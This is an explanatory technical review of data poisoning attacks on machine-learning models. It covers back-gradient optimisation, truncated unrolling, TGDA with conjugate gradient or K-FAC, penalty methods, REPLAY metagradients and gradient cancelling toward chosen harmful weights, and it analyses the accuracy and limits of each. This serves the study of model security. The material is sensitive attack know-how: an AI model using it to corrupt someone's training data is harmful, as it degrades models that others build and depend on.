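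The attacker would need to know every w_t to calculate these terms for a particular victim. The weights depend on the random starting weights, the order of the batches and the augmentation (random changes, such as crops and flips, that the victim applies to training images). Poison that works at one point in one training run may do little at another point or in another run. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found in *MetaPoison* that poison computed against a single network overfitted to that network's weights at that point in training, and failed to steer networks that began from new random weights.

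Even a small change in data order can alter a training image's influence score. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a network twice on part of MNIST, swapping only the first two images of the digit 1 between runs. An image that scored high when it came early in training scored much lower when it came later. Three standard methods of scoring influence all gave inconsistent results when the researchers shuffled the data.

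### How accurate are the approximations?

Most of the evidence comes from influence functions, which use the same inverse Hessian to predict what happens when someone removes a training example. For a dataset of n examples, the predicted change in the loss on a test example z_t after removing z is

(1/n) ∇ℓ(z_t, w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w*),

where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Researchers can check the prediction by removing z and retraining. A poisoner changes pixels instead of removing examples, so this is an indirect test of the attack, but both calculations suffer if the inverse Hessian is a poor guide to training.

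Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, first tested a network small enough to compute its Hessian exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. They ranked training examples by predicted effect and compared this with the ranking by actual effect after retraining, where a rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty it was 0.51, and they had to add damping because the Hessian was singular. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding depth also reduced it, even with the exact Hessian, so approximating the Hessian cannot be the only cause of the errors.

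They then tested larger networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay. Each correlation covers the 40 training images with the highest predicted influence on the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
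| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The small network has 2,600 weights, LeNet has 44,000, and the others have many more. The decline varies across settings, and ResNet-18's correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 without weight decay. Basu and his co-authors also retrained from the trained weights, which matches the formula more closely than retraining from scratch.

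On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, partly because the effect of removing one photograph is hard to measure. Training the original model for two more passes over all the data lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, a change that could hide the effect of removing a single photograph. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue more generally that removing one example has a tiny effect compared with the variation between training runs, so a low correlation does not prove that the prediction is wrong on average.

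*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining to five sources. The three largest are that the influence-function formula describes retraining from the current weights instead of the initial ones, that damping keeps the weights close to their current values, and that the network has not finished training. The errors from using a linear approximation and from solving the linear system inexactly are much smaller.

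They concluded that influence functions accurately predict how a trained network would change if it stopped fitting one example while its weights, and its predictions on the training data, stayed close to what they were. This differs from the effect of retraining without the example, and they call it the proximal Bregman response function. On MNIST, the predicted changes in test loss for ResNet-20 had a correlation of 0.81 with the changes under this function, but only 0.09 with those from retraining from the original starting weights. For a simple multilayer network the figures were 0.98 and −0.55. Each experiment removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but the contrast appeared across several networks.

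This makes influence functions useful for finding mislabelled examples in a model that already exists. They are less useful to a poisoner whose victim trains from scratch, because the victim's network does not start from the attacker's trained weights or stay close to the predictions of the attacker's model.

Later work has separated errors in the approximation from differences between runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that averaging over several trained models can reduce the error from assuming that retraining starts at the final weights. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoided the approximation by fixing the random initialisation and data order and differentiating through the whole training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the resulting predictions of the effect of removing training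 data as near-perfect. But *MathaMAGICal* (2026) cautions that such scores describe only the run that produced them, and that rankings may not carry over to another random seed. So even an accurate derivative can mislead an attacker who does not know the details of the victim's training run.

### The first direct attempt: back-gradient optimisation

Years before *MAGIC*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, tried to poison a deep network by differentiating through its training. They argued that the implicit formula was impractical because the attacker must train the network to high precision before every update to the poisoned data. Their method instead stops training after a limited number of steps, T, and works backwards from the resulting weights, w_T.

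The attacker begins with a = ∇_w L(D_val, w_T), which measures how the validation loss depends on the final weights, and with a metagradient g set to zero. For each step, going back from T to 1, the attacker updates three quantities:

g ← g − η [∇_x∇_w ℓ(z_p, w_t)]ᵀ a

a ← a − η H_t a

w_{t−1} ← w_t + η ∇L(w_t)

The first line adds the poison's effect at that step, and the second carries the sensitivity a back to the previous step. The third recovers the earlier weights by adding back the gradient step, so the attacker does not have to store them. For a network the size of ResNet-18, storing 100,000 steps would take about 4.4 terabytes. The method does not require solving a linear system or training to convergence. After the last step, g gives the direction in which to move the poisoned example.

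The attack worked on small networks with one hidden layer of ten units. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained such a network on 100 emails and raised its error on spam to as much as 25% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. The error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%. On a malware dataset, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

They then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, using MNIST images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. They added 10 poisoned images to 1,000 training images and repeated the test on five splits of the data. The network's error rose only slightly, and not significantly. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while randomly mislabelled images raised it to 2.1%. Poisoned images computed against logistic regression had no effect on the network.

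Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient to very small amounts of poison, at least in this simple case, but said a more systematic evaluation was needed. Their experiment does not show whether the network was resilient or the attack was weak. The poisoned images for the convolutional network looked identical to the originals, while those for logistic regression had visibly changed, so the optimisation may have found little useful direction to follow. Huang and colleagues later pointed out that numerical errors grow with every training step an attacker differentiates through, which could distort the gradient in this kind of calculation.

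## Can an attacker differentiate through the training of a deep network?

An attacker who can repeat a training run exactly can compute its metagradient exactly, even for a large network, though this has been practical only since 2025. Earlier attacks on deep networks approximated the metagradient, for instance from the last few training steps alone or from the curvature of the loss at the current weights. Computing an exact metagradient takes as much computation as several training runs, so attackers with limited computing power may still prefer an approximation.

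### Differentiating through the last few steps

Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through all T steps of training. Truncated unrolling stops after the last K of them. For gradient descent with learning rate η, this gives

g_K = −η Σ [∇_x∇_w ℓ(z_p, w_t)]ᵀ (I − ηH_{t+1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ∇_w L(D_val, w_T),

where t runs over the last K steps. Read from the right, the formula follows the same backward steps as before. The attacker has to store only the last K sets of weights.

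The sum leaves out everything the poison did earlier in training. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) contains a proof that the resulting error shrinks exponentially with K if training ends near a minimum around which the loss is strongly convex. For a loss that is strongly convex everywhere, *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a bound proportional to

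(1 − ηα)^K / (ηα),

where α is a lower limit on the curvature. In the one-weight regression model, with its curvature of 6 and factor of 0.4 per step, ten steps leave an error of about 0.01%.

In a deep network, the curvature differs enormously between directions. Suppose the model had a second direction with a curvature of 0.06. The factor there would be 0.994, and the last ten steps would capture only 6% of the response. Leaving out the earlier steps also distorts the direction of the metagradient. The full response to a push is inversely proportional to the curvature, so the flat direction should respond 100 times as strongly as the steep one. With ten steps, the attacker calculates a ratio of only about 6, and with one step, a ratio of 1.

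Noise in training can make a short horizon more misleading. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) used a simple quadratic model to analyse learning rates chosen by looking one step ahead. This method worked perfectly when training had no noise or the curvature was the same in every direction, but badly when training was noisy and the curvature uneven, as in most neural networks. The result is about learning rates, so it applies to poisoning only by analogy.

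A larger K reduces the error but takes more memory. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) describes this bias as significant in large problems, where memory may allow only a small K, and proposes random directions as an alternative. The attacker picks a random change v to the poison, tracks how the weights respond to it as training proceeds, and multiplies the resulting rate of change in the validation loss by v. The average of many such estimates approaches the true metagradient, and the attacker never has to work backwards through training. Single estimates are noisy. If v is Gaussian and the poison has d adjustable numbers, an estimate is typically about √d times as long as the true metagradient. For 1,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is a factor of about 1,750.

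MetaPoison, the targeted attack by Huang and colleagues, unrolls only two training steps, despite the truncation error this introduces, and averages the result over a group of networks.

### Using the curvature at the current weights

Unrolling and the implicit formula are closely related. If the weights stay at a minimum while the attacker unrolls more and more steps, the terms add up to

η [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …] = H⁻¹,

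provided that every factor shrinks what it multiplies. This is why the step-by-step response in the regression model approached the implicit formula's value of 1/6. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, derive this connection and note that a single unrolled step amounts to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix.

In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues used the implicit formula to attack deep networks, in a method called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). The attacks on convex models first train the victim to a minimum and then calculate how to change the poison. TGDA makes the calculation at whatever weights a simulated victim currently has, and then trains that victim a little further. Write f for the training loss on the clean and poisoned data, ℓ for the validation loss and x for the poison. The two updates are

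x ← x + α [−∇_wx f · (∇_ww f)⁻¹ · ∇_w ℓ],

w ← w − β ∇_w f,

where α and β are step sizes. The matrix ∇_ww f is the Hessian, and ∇_wx f describes how the training gradient changes with the poison. The bracket is the total derivative of ℓ, which includes the poison's effect through the weights. TGDA finds the product with the inverse Hessian by the conjugate gradient method.

Each round has m attacker updates and n victim updates. Lu and colleagues usually chose m = 1 and n = 20. They argued that the single victim update common in earlier attacks poorly represents a victim who trains to convergence. On a three-layer network for MNIST, the attack did almost nothing when the simulated victim never updated, and it did more damage with 20 victim updates per round than with one. With 20 attacker updates and one victim update, it did slightly more damage still but took ten times as much computation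 as the usual setting.

The simulated victim keeps its weights from one round to the next, so it trains on poison that keeps changing, whereas a real victim trains on the finished poison throughout. Restarting from the clean model's weights in every round, which might seem more realistic, weakened the attack on all three models that Lu and colleagues tried. In either case, the formula assumes that the simulated victim has reached a minimum, which it usually has not, so the errors described earlier for unfinished training apply.

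### Producing all the poison at once

TGDA trains a second network, a generator, that takes clean training images and their labels and outputs poisoned versions of the images, instead of optimising poisoned examples one at a time. The generator has three fully connected layers for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, it is a convolutional autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it.

The attacker now adjusts the generator's weights θ instead of the pixels, using the chain rule to turn the derivative with respect to the images into one with respect to θ. A single update changes all the poisoned images together, and the running time does not grow with the poison budget. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, TGDA took 75 hours, compared with 2,153 for back-gradient optimisation. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it took 162 hours even after Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and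 ran the attack on eight graphics processors. They considered that larger datasets such as ImageNet still required too much computation.

Before the attack, Lu and colleagues train the generator to reproduce its inputs, so that the poison starts out close to genuine images. The attack was much weaker without this step. They call the attack clean-label because the labels never change, although its objective does not explicitly limit changes to the pixels. They also suspect that the generator may not be expressive enough to produce very strong poison against neural networks. If so, a weak result could be due to the generator's limits as well as the victim's resistance.

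### A cheaper approximation of the curvature

Liao and colleagues sped up TGDA by replacing its conjugate gradient calculation with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). K-FAC approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix one layer at a time. For a layer with d₂ inputs and d₁ outputs, it uses two small matrices. A is the average of aaᵀ over the training examples, where a is the layer's input, and B is a similar average for gradients at the layer's output. The Kronecker product B ⊗ A, which multiplies every entry of B by the whole of A, stands in for the layer's full curvature matrix. Its inverse is easy to apply:

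(B ⊗ A)⁻¹ v = B⁻¹ V A⁻¹,

where V is the vector v arranged in the shape of the layer's weights.

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Its full curvature matrix would take about 275 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, while A and B together take about 2 megabytes. K-FAC saves this memory by ignoring interactions between layers and treating a layer's inputs as unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. Liao and colleagues add damping to A and B so that both have usable inverses.

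They first compared methods on linear regression with 100 examples, where the exact inverse is available for checking. With 10 weights, ten conjugate gradient steps were more accurate than K-FAC. With 500 weights, the relative error was 8% for ten conjugate gradient steps, 24% for 20 terms of the infinite sum above, and 0.8% for K-FAC. But for linear regression, the matrix that K-FAC approximates has exactly the form K-FAC assumes, so the test shows how the other methods lose accuracy as the number of weights grows, but not how accurate K-FAC is on a deep network.

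The poisoning test is more informative. Liao and colleagues ran TGDA with each method at a budget ε of 3%, then retrained the victims on the poisoned data. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs, and the time the attack took.

| Victim | Conjugate gradient | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 (0.7 hours) | 5.40 (0.4 hours) |
| Multilayer network, MNIST | 1.48 (7.3 hours) | 3.99 (3.2 hours) |
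| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 (21.5 hours) | 3.44 (6.2 hours) |

K-FAC made the attack faster and stronger. On the two neural networks, the accuracy drop slightly exceeded the share of poisoned data. BOME, a competing method that uses only first derivatives, was about as fast as K-FAC but lowered the networks' accuracy by only 1.63 and 2.15 points.

The size of the improvement on logistic regression is surprising, because the training loss is convex and its Gauss–Newton matrix equals its Hessian, so K-FAC is the cruder description of the curvature there. Conjugate gradient, run for a limited number of steps on small batches, had probably been returning poor solutions, so part of TGDA's earlier weakness may have come from the solver. Both neural networks in the test were small, and the convolutional one had a clean accuracy of only 64%.

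K-FAC also works on larger models. Liao and colleagues used it to reduce the influence of mislabelled examples while training BERT, a language model with 110 million weights. On one dataset, with all of BERT's layers trainable, K-FAC took 33 minutes, compared with 77 for conjugate gradient. But a better approximation of the metagradient does not always give the best attack. When Liao and colleagues made unlearnable examples by perturbing every training image, a simpler method without bilevel optimisation did more damage in under half an hour than K-FAC did in 3.8 hours.

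### Turning the training condition into a penalty

Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. The attacker treats the victim's weights as additional unknowns and adds a penalty whenever they are not a stationary point of the training loss:

minimise J(w) + (γ/2) ‖∇_w L(D_train ∪ D_p, w)‖² over D_p and w.

J is the attacker's cost, such as the negative of the validation loss. The attacker updates w several times, then the poison once, and repeats. The attacker gradually increases γ, which forces w closer to a stationary point.

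The method still recovers the implicit formula. Let r be the training gradient that remains at the best w for a given γ. At that point the derivative of the whole expression with respect to w is zero:

∇J + γHr = 0, so γr = −H⁻¹∇J.

The derivative with respect to a poisoned example is γ [∇_x∇_w ℓ]ᵀ r. Substituting γr = −H⁻¹ ∇J gives −[∇_x∇_w ℓ]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇J, which is exactly the implicit formula at those weights. The attacker therefore gets the inverse-Hessian product, up to sign, by multiplying r, the small gradient left over from training, by γ.

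In the regression model, this comes close to the exact derivative. The training gradient is 6w − 4, so the training loss is lowest at w = 0.667, and the loss on the two clean points is 2.5(w − 1)². With γ = 10, the best w is 0.662, where the training gradient is −0.028. The training gradient changes with the poisoned label at a rate of −1, so multiplying −0.028 by γ and by −1 gives a derivative of 0.282. The exact value at the true minimum is 0.278, and with γ = 100 the two agree to three decimal places.

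Each weight update in Mehra and Hamm's method needs one product of the Hessian with a vector, and memory use does not grow with the number of training steps. The method can also work when the Hessian has no inverse. In synthetic problems with such Hessians, Mehra and Hamm found that their method reached the solution while truncated unrolling and an implicit method did not.

With a nonconvex loss, though, the penalty is also zero at saddle points and maxima, where a victim's training would be unlikely to end. Mehra and Hamm reduce this risk by adding a multiple of the training loss and shrinking it as the optimisation proceeds. Their convergence proof shows only that the result satisfies the first-order conditions of the rewritten problem. Where training has several solutions, the method tends towards the one that suits the attacker best. It adjusts the simulated victim's weights partly to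 serve the attacker's objective, which real training does not do, so an attacker has to check the poison by retraining.

In their main poisoning experiment, the victim trained only a final layer on top of a frozen network. This is a convex problem, so the experiment does not test the method on training from scratch. They added one slightly altered image to a dataset of dogs and fish, aiming to make the classifier mislabel a chosen test image. For the same amount of distortion, the penalty method succeeded more often than an earlier attack that did not use bilevel optimisation.

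### Exact metagradients by replaying training

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues went back to differentiating through the whole of training. Their backward recurrence is that of back-gradient optimisation, written for any training step w_{t+1} = h_t(w_t, x_p), where w_t now includes anything else the training algorithm keeps between steps, such as momentum. It starts from a_T = ∇_w L(D_val, w_T) and continues with

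a_t = (∂h_t/∂w_t)ᵀ a_{t+1},

g = Σ (∂h_t/∂x_p)ᵀ a_{t+1}, with t running from 0 to T − 1.

For gradient descent, ∂h_t/∂w_t is the familiar factor I − ηH_t.

The attacker needs the weights w_t from every training step, in reverse order. Back-gradient optimisation recovers them only approximately, because it adds back the gradient at the later weights instead of the earlier ones. In the regression model, one step from w = 1 leads to 0.8, and adding back the gradient at 0.8 gives 0.88 rather than 1. Storing the weights from every step avoids this error but takes too much space.

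Engstrom and colleagues use a compromise called REPLAY, which stores some states and recomputes the rest. With T = 1,000 steps and k = 10, it works like this:

1. Run through training and save the states at steps 0, 100, 200, and so on up to 900.
2. Restart from step 900 and save every tenth state up to 990.
3. Restart from step 990, save each state, and work backwards through those ten steps.
4. Delete those ten states, restart from step 980, and continue in the same way back to step 0.

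At any moment, the attacker stores about 30 states instead of 1,000. In general, REPLAY stores about k·log_k(T) states and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. In this example, training runs four times, with the original run followed by one replay for each of the three levels. A larger k saves time but takes more memory. With k = 32, the attacker would store about 64 states and train about three times. For a network the size of ResNet-18 trained for 100,000 steps, k = 10 would reduce the storage for the weights from 4.4 terabytes to about 2.2 gigabytes but require six training runs.

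The replayed steps have to reproduce the original run exactly, so the attacker fixes the data order, the augmentation and every other random choice. The backward calculation also has to differentiate through steps that themselves contain gradients, which Engstrom and colleagues estimate takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Their software cannot use some of the usual shortcuts, such as low-precision arithmetic.

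Each update of the poison needs only one such calculation, which returns the derivative with respect to every pixel of every poisoned image. The calculation can also cover many validation images at once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* notes that a single replay can measure any linear combination of outputs, and the average validation loss is one such combination.

### Why exact gradients were useless at first

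When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were generally unhelpful for optimisation, and many were infinite. Repeated growth is one possible cause. At the 4% growth per step found earlier near w = 0 in the loss (w² − 1)², the derivative would exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 2,300 steps.

Even a finite and correct metagradient can fail to predict the effect of a change. In the earlier example, a tiny change moved the trained weight from about 1 to about −1, and even the exact derivative does not predict that jump. Gradient steps are reliable only where the gradient changes slowly, a property called smoothness. Engstrom and colleagues apply the same idea to the relationship between the training data and the trained model, and call it metasmoothness.

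They measure it by training three models. They choose a random direction v in which to change the training images and a small step h. The first model trains on the original data, the second on the data shifted by hv, and the third on the data shifted by 2hv, with everything else identical. If θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ are the resulting weights, the score is

Ŝ = Σ d_i · sign(θ₁ − θ₀)_i · sign(θ₂ − θ₁)_i / Σ d_i, where d_i = |θ₂ − θ₀|_i.

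The score approaches 1 when the weights keep moving in the same direction as the data change, and −1 when they reverse. Suppose one weight ends at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 in the three runs, and another at 0, 0.3 and 0.1. The first rises both times and contributes 0.4, while the second reverses and contributes −0.1, so the score is (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.6. The calculation uses no metagradient, so numerical errors in REPLAY cannot affect it.

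Engstrom and colleagues used the score to choose among variations of ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10. Standard training scored poorly. Several changes improved it:

- placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using the statistics of the current batch, before the nonlinear functions instead of after them;
- scaling down the output of the last layer;
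- widening the network;
- adjusting the batch size.

For the poisoning attack, they also used average pooling in place of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of an image. A tiny change in the input can switch which value is largest, whereas an average changes gradually.

The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. More importantly for an attacker, the score strongly predicted how far metagradient steps could raise the validation loss. Training with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that divides by the square root of a running average, also included a small constant added under the root. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, and the constant keeps the metagradient from blowing up there.

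### From a metagradient to an attack

The attack on ResNet-9 starts with 1,000 genuine training images as the initial poison. In each iteration, the attacker trains a new network from random weights on newly shuffled data and uses REPLAY to calculate the metagradient on a sample of validation images. The attacker then moves every poisoned value by a fixed amount in the direction of the metagradient's sign and brings any out-of-range values back within the permitted range. The labels can also become mixtures of several classes. The attack lowered the network's accuracy from 92% to 78%.

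Each metagradient is exact only for one training run, so it matters that every iteration uses a new random start. This prevents the poison from overfitting to the weights or data order of a single run. TGDA, by contrast, trains its simulated victim in one continuous run.

The size of a network no longer rules out differentiating through its training. Engstrom and colleagues report that REPLAY can compute exact metagradients for models with billions of weights and thousands of training steps. *GUILD* (2026) uses the method to measure how each demonstration affects a robot's trained behaviour, and describes its memory requirements as practical.

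The largest published applications are easier than poisoning. In their two-billion-parameter example, Engstrom and colleagues selected data for a language model instead of changing the data's content. They trained only a small set of additional parameters and calculated the effect of giving examples more weight at a single step, 150 steps before the end of training, so the backward calculation had to cover only those 150 steps. A poisoner who alters examples that appear throughout training has to carry the calculation back to the beginning. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes exact metagradients as available for moderate-sized models and datasets, and differentiates through segments of training for larger ones.

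Even with an exact metagradient, the attacker's problem is nonconvex, so following the gradient can still end at a poor local maximum, as in the regression example. The damage an attack achieves is therefore only a lower bound on what is possible, and a failed attack does not show that the network is safe. The attack may also overfit. When Engstrom and colleagues selected training data using only a few dozen target examples, results improved faster on those examples than on others.

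Finally, the attacker computes the metagradient through a simulation of the victim's training. Engstrom and colleagues changed the network and its training to make the metagradients useful, but a real attacker usually cannot get the victim to make the same changes. Their poison still lowered the accuracy of a standard version of the network, but by less.

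## Can an attacker pick the final weights first and construct data that lead to them?

An attacker can choose harmful weights first, calculate a minimum amount of poison needed to produce them, and search for suitable data without simulating any training. However, for a deep network, a successful search does not guarantee that the victim's training will end at those weights.

In the KKT attack on convex models, Koh and his co-authors fixed the target weights and looked for poison that made the training gradient zero at those weights. Lu and colleagues extended this approach to neural networks in a 2023 paper and worked out how much poison a given target requires.

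### The reachability condition

Let w be the target weights. Write g(clean) for the average gradient of the loss over the clean data at w, and g(poison) for the average over the poison. The target is reachable if some permitted poison satisfies

(1 − λ) g(clean) + λ g(poison) = 0,

where λ is the poisoned share of the final dataset. Since λ/(1 − λ) is the budget ε, this is the same as

g(poison) = −g(clean)/ε.

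At a budget of 3%, the poison's average gradient must point opposite to the clean data's average gradient and be 33 times as long. Any target that an attacker can reach with one budget can also be reached with a larger one, because the attacker can fill the extra places with clean examples and poison in the same proportions as before, so that their gradients also cancel.

In least-squares regression, any positive budget is enough if inputs and labels can be arbitrarily large. Take the model y = wx with the clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2), and let the target be w = 0. At the target, a point's gradient is −xy, so the clean gradients sum to −5 and their average is g(clean) = −2.5. With one poisoned point, a budget of 50%, the attacker needs a gradient of 5, which (1, −5) provides. With a hundred copies of each clean point and only two poisoned points, a budget of 1%, the attacker can use (1,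 −250) twice. When Lu and colleagues ran their attack on a small regression problem, it reached the target at every budget they tried, and the poison lay further from the clean data when the budget was smaller.

### A minimum budget for logistic regression

Logistic regression is different because a single example can push only so hard in one important direction. Let x̃ be an example's features multiplied by its label, which is 1 or −1, and let t = ⟨w, x̃⟩ be the inner product of the weights with x̃. This number, the margin, is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)) and its gradient is −x̃/(1 + e^t), so

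⟨w, gradient⟩ = −t/(1 + e^t).

The fraction t/(1 + e^t) is largest where (t − 1)e^t = 1, at t ≈ 1.278, and its value there is about 0.278. This value is W(1/e), where W is Lambert's function: W(v) is the number u for which u·e^u = v. However extreme the poison, ⟨w, g(poison)⟩ therefore cannot fall below −0.278. Taking the inner product of the reachability condition with w gives

⟨w, g(clean)⟩ = −ε ⟨w, g(poison)⟩ ≤ ε W(1/e),

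and hence

ε ≥ τ = max(⟨w, g(clean)⟩ / W(1/e), 0).

If the inner product is 0.014, then τ is 0.014/0.278, or about 5%. No 3% poison of any kind can produce those weights.

The bound has a simple explanation. At harmful weights, the clean examples that the model gets confidently wrong pull the weights towards zero. The poison has to push the weights outwards, and only examples that the model already classifies correctly do that. But such an example has almost no gradient if the model is very confident about it.

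For two classes and unlimited inputs, meeting the threshold is also sufficient. The attacker can place all the poison at a single point x̃ = α g(clean), and a suitable α exists exactly when the budget is at least τ. The calculation needs only the target weights and one pass over the clean data.

### More classes and neural networks

With c classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the denominator becomes W((c − 1)/e), which is about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for 200. The proven minimum is therefore lower than the two-class formula suggests. The condition is now only necessary, so a budget above this minimum may still be too small to reach the target.

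The same bound holds for a neural network, with the inner product taken over the last layer's weights and their gradient. Meeting it is also insufficient because the poison must cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers too, and real inputs may be unable to produce the features the last layer would need. Limits on pixel values can only raise the true minimum.

The results tables in the 2023 paper use the two-class formula even for models with ten or 200 classes, because Lu and colleagues found it a much better guide to what their attack could achieve. The formula does not give the proven bound for these models. For the ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10, the paper gives τ as 1.29, or 129%, but the proven bound for ten classes is about 33%.

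The distinction matters for one of the paper's experiments. TGDA, the earlier attack by the same researchers, had produced a ten-class logistic regression model with a budget of 100%. The paper lists τ for that model as 233%, which would be impossible if that were the true minimum. If 233% is the two-class value, as elsewhere in the paper, the ten-class bound is about 59%, which is consistent with the 100% budget.

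### Finding harmful weights by changing them directly

An attacker also needs a target worth reaching. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, studied what happens when someone overwrites a trained network's weights, with no poisoned data and no retraining. Among all changes of a small length r, the change

a = r ∇L/‖∇L‖

raises the loss fastest. If the limit applies to each weight separately, the best change is r times the sign of each entry of the gradient. With this second version, changing the weights of a ResNet-34 by at most 0.001 each reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 72.5% to 22.2%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, because a random direction among millions of weights is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

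With 3% poison, TGDA moved the weights of a small convolutional network for MNIST by 74% of their original size, but accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points. When Lu and colleagues corrupted the weights directly, a smaller change of 50% lowered accuracy by 24.8 points. The poison moved the weights far enough to do great damage, but in a much less harmful direction.

However, the gradient-based method used for comparison does not always find the worst case. At a change of 10%, random corruption lowered the same MNIST network's accuracy by 27 points, while the gradient-based method lowered it by 0.4. Sun and colleagues proved their guarantee for the gradient-based method only for small changes, assuming that the loss is convex near the trained weights.

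Stronger corruption generally yields a more harmful target but also a higher τ. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend preparing several targets of different strengths and discarding those whose τ exceeds the budget. The attacker then tries to construct poison for the rest, drops any for which this fails, and keeps the target that lowers validation accuracy most.

### The gradient-cancelling algorithm

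Given a target w, the attacker minimises

½ ‖g(clean) + ε g(poison)‖²

over the poisoned examples. The expression is zero exactly when the target is a stationary point of the loss on the combined data. The algorithm, called gradient cancelling, works as follows:

1. Copy a random sample of clean training images to use as the initial poison.
2. Calculate g(clean) at the target weights. The target never moves, so this needs doing only once.
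3. Calculate g(poison) and move the pixels of each poisoned image to reduce the objective.
4. Bring the images back within the permitted range, if there is one, and return to step 3.

For n clean examples, the derivative with respect to the features x_j of one poisoned example is

(1/n) [∇_x∇_w ℓ(z_j, w)]ᵀ [g(clean) + ε g(poison)].

Automatic differentiation computes this with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient requires. The attacker does not need an inverse Hessian or a record of training, and does not retrain the victim between updates. In the experiments, the labels stayed fixed and the attack ran for 1,000 rounds.

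Mehra and Hamm's penalty method contains the same squared gradient, but it updates the simulated victim's weights along with the poison, whereas gradient cancelling keeps them fixed. Fixing the weights makes each step simpler, but the attacker then depends on a good choice of target weights.

The search for poisoned data can fail even when a solution exists, because the objective is generally not convex in the pixels of a fixed set of images and gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. The objective is convex if the attacker can choose what fraction of the poison each possible example makes up, since the average gradient is linear in those fractions.

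### Checking the threshold

The clearest test used the logical function OR. Lu and colleagues repeated its four input points 50 times each with a little noise, and logistic regression trained on these 200 examples classified all of them correctly. They then chose a grid of target weights that misclassified every example. Gradient cancelling reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% when the budget was at least τ, but not when it was smaller.

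A second case has three examples, with a single feature and a bias term. The examples at −1 and 1 are positive and the one at 0 is negative. Training on them gives the feature a weight of zero and sets the bias to ln 2, so the model gives every input a 2/3 probability of being positive. If the attacker wants to double the bias, which would raise this probability to 4/5, the threshold τ is about 67%. With a budget of 52%, the gradient cancelling objective got stuck above zero at every learning rate tried. Dividing the target weights by 1.1 lowered τ to about 51%, and gradient cancelling then brought the objective to zero with the same budget.

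Results were similar on a synthetic dataset with ten features and on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, although the transition was less sharp in higher dimensions. Lu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the search becoming harder.

They also ran the attack on ten-class MNIST models, including two neural networks, with as much poison as clean data. For targets whose τ was above this 100% budget, the combined gradient levelled off without reaching zero, and it levelled off at a larger value the further τ was above the budget. These runs are weaker evidence than the two-class tests because τ was again the two-class value. When the gradient doesn't reach zero, suitable poison may not exist, or gradient descent may just have failed to find it.

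### When a zero gradient is not enough

As with the KKT attack, cancelling the gradient guarantees that the target is a minimum only if the loss is convex. For example, if the loss is (w² − 1)², which has two valleys, poison that adds a slope of 1.5 everywhere makes the gradient zero at w = 0.5. That point is a local maximum, so training will end near 0.65 or −1.15 instead.

A target of 0.7 works better because adding a slope of about 1.43 makes it a minimum with positive curvature. But there is another minimum near −1.14, and a victim that starts from −0.5 will end there. The attacker has made the harmful weights a possible outcome of training, but not the likely one. Lu and colleagues note that the definition of reachability could include requirements on curvature or stability, but their algorithm does not enforce any.

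They tested the poison by retraining from scratch, and near τ it reduced accuracy by about as much as corrupting the weights directly. This is encouraging for an attacker, but it does not show that training reached the target weights, since many different weights can perform equally badly.

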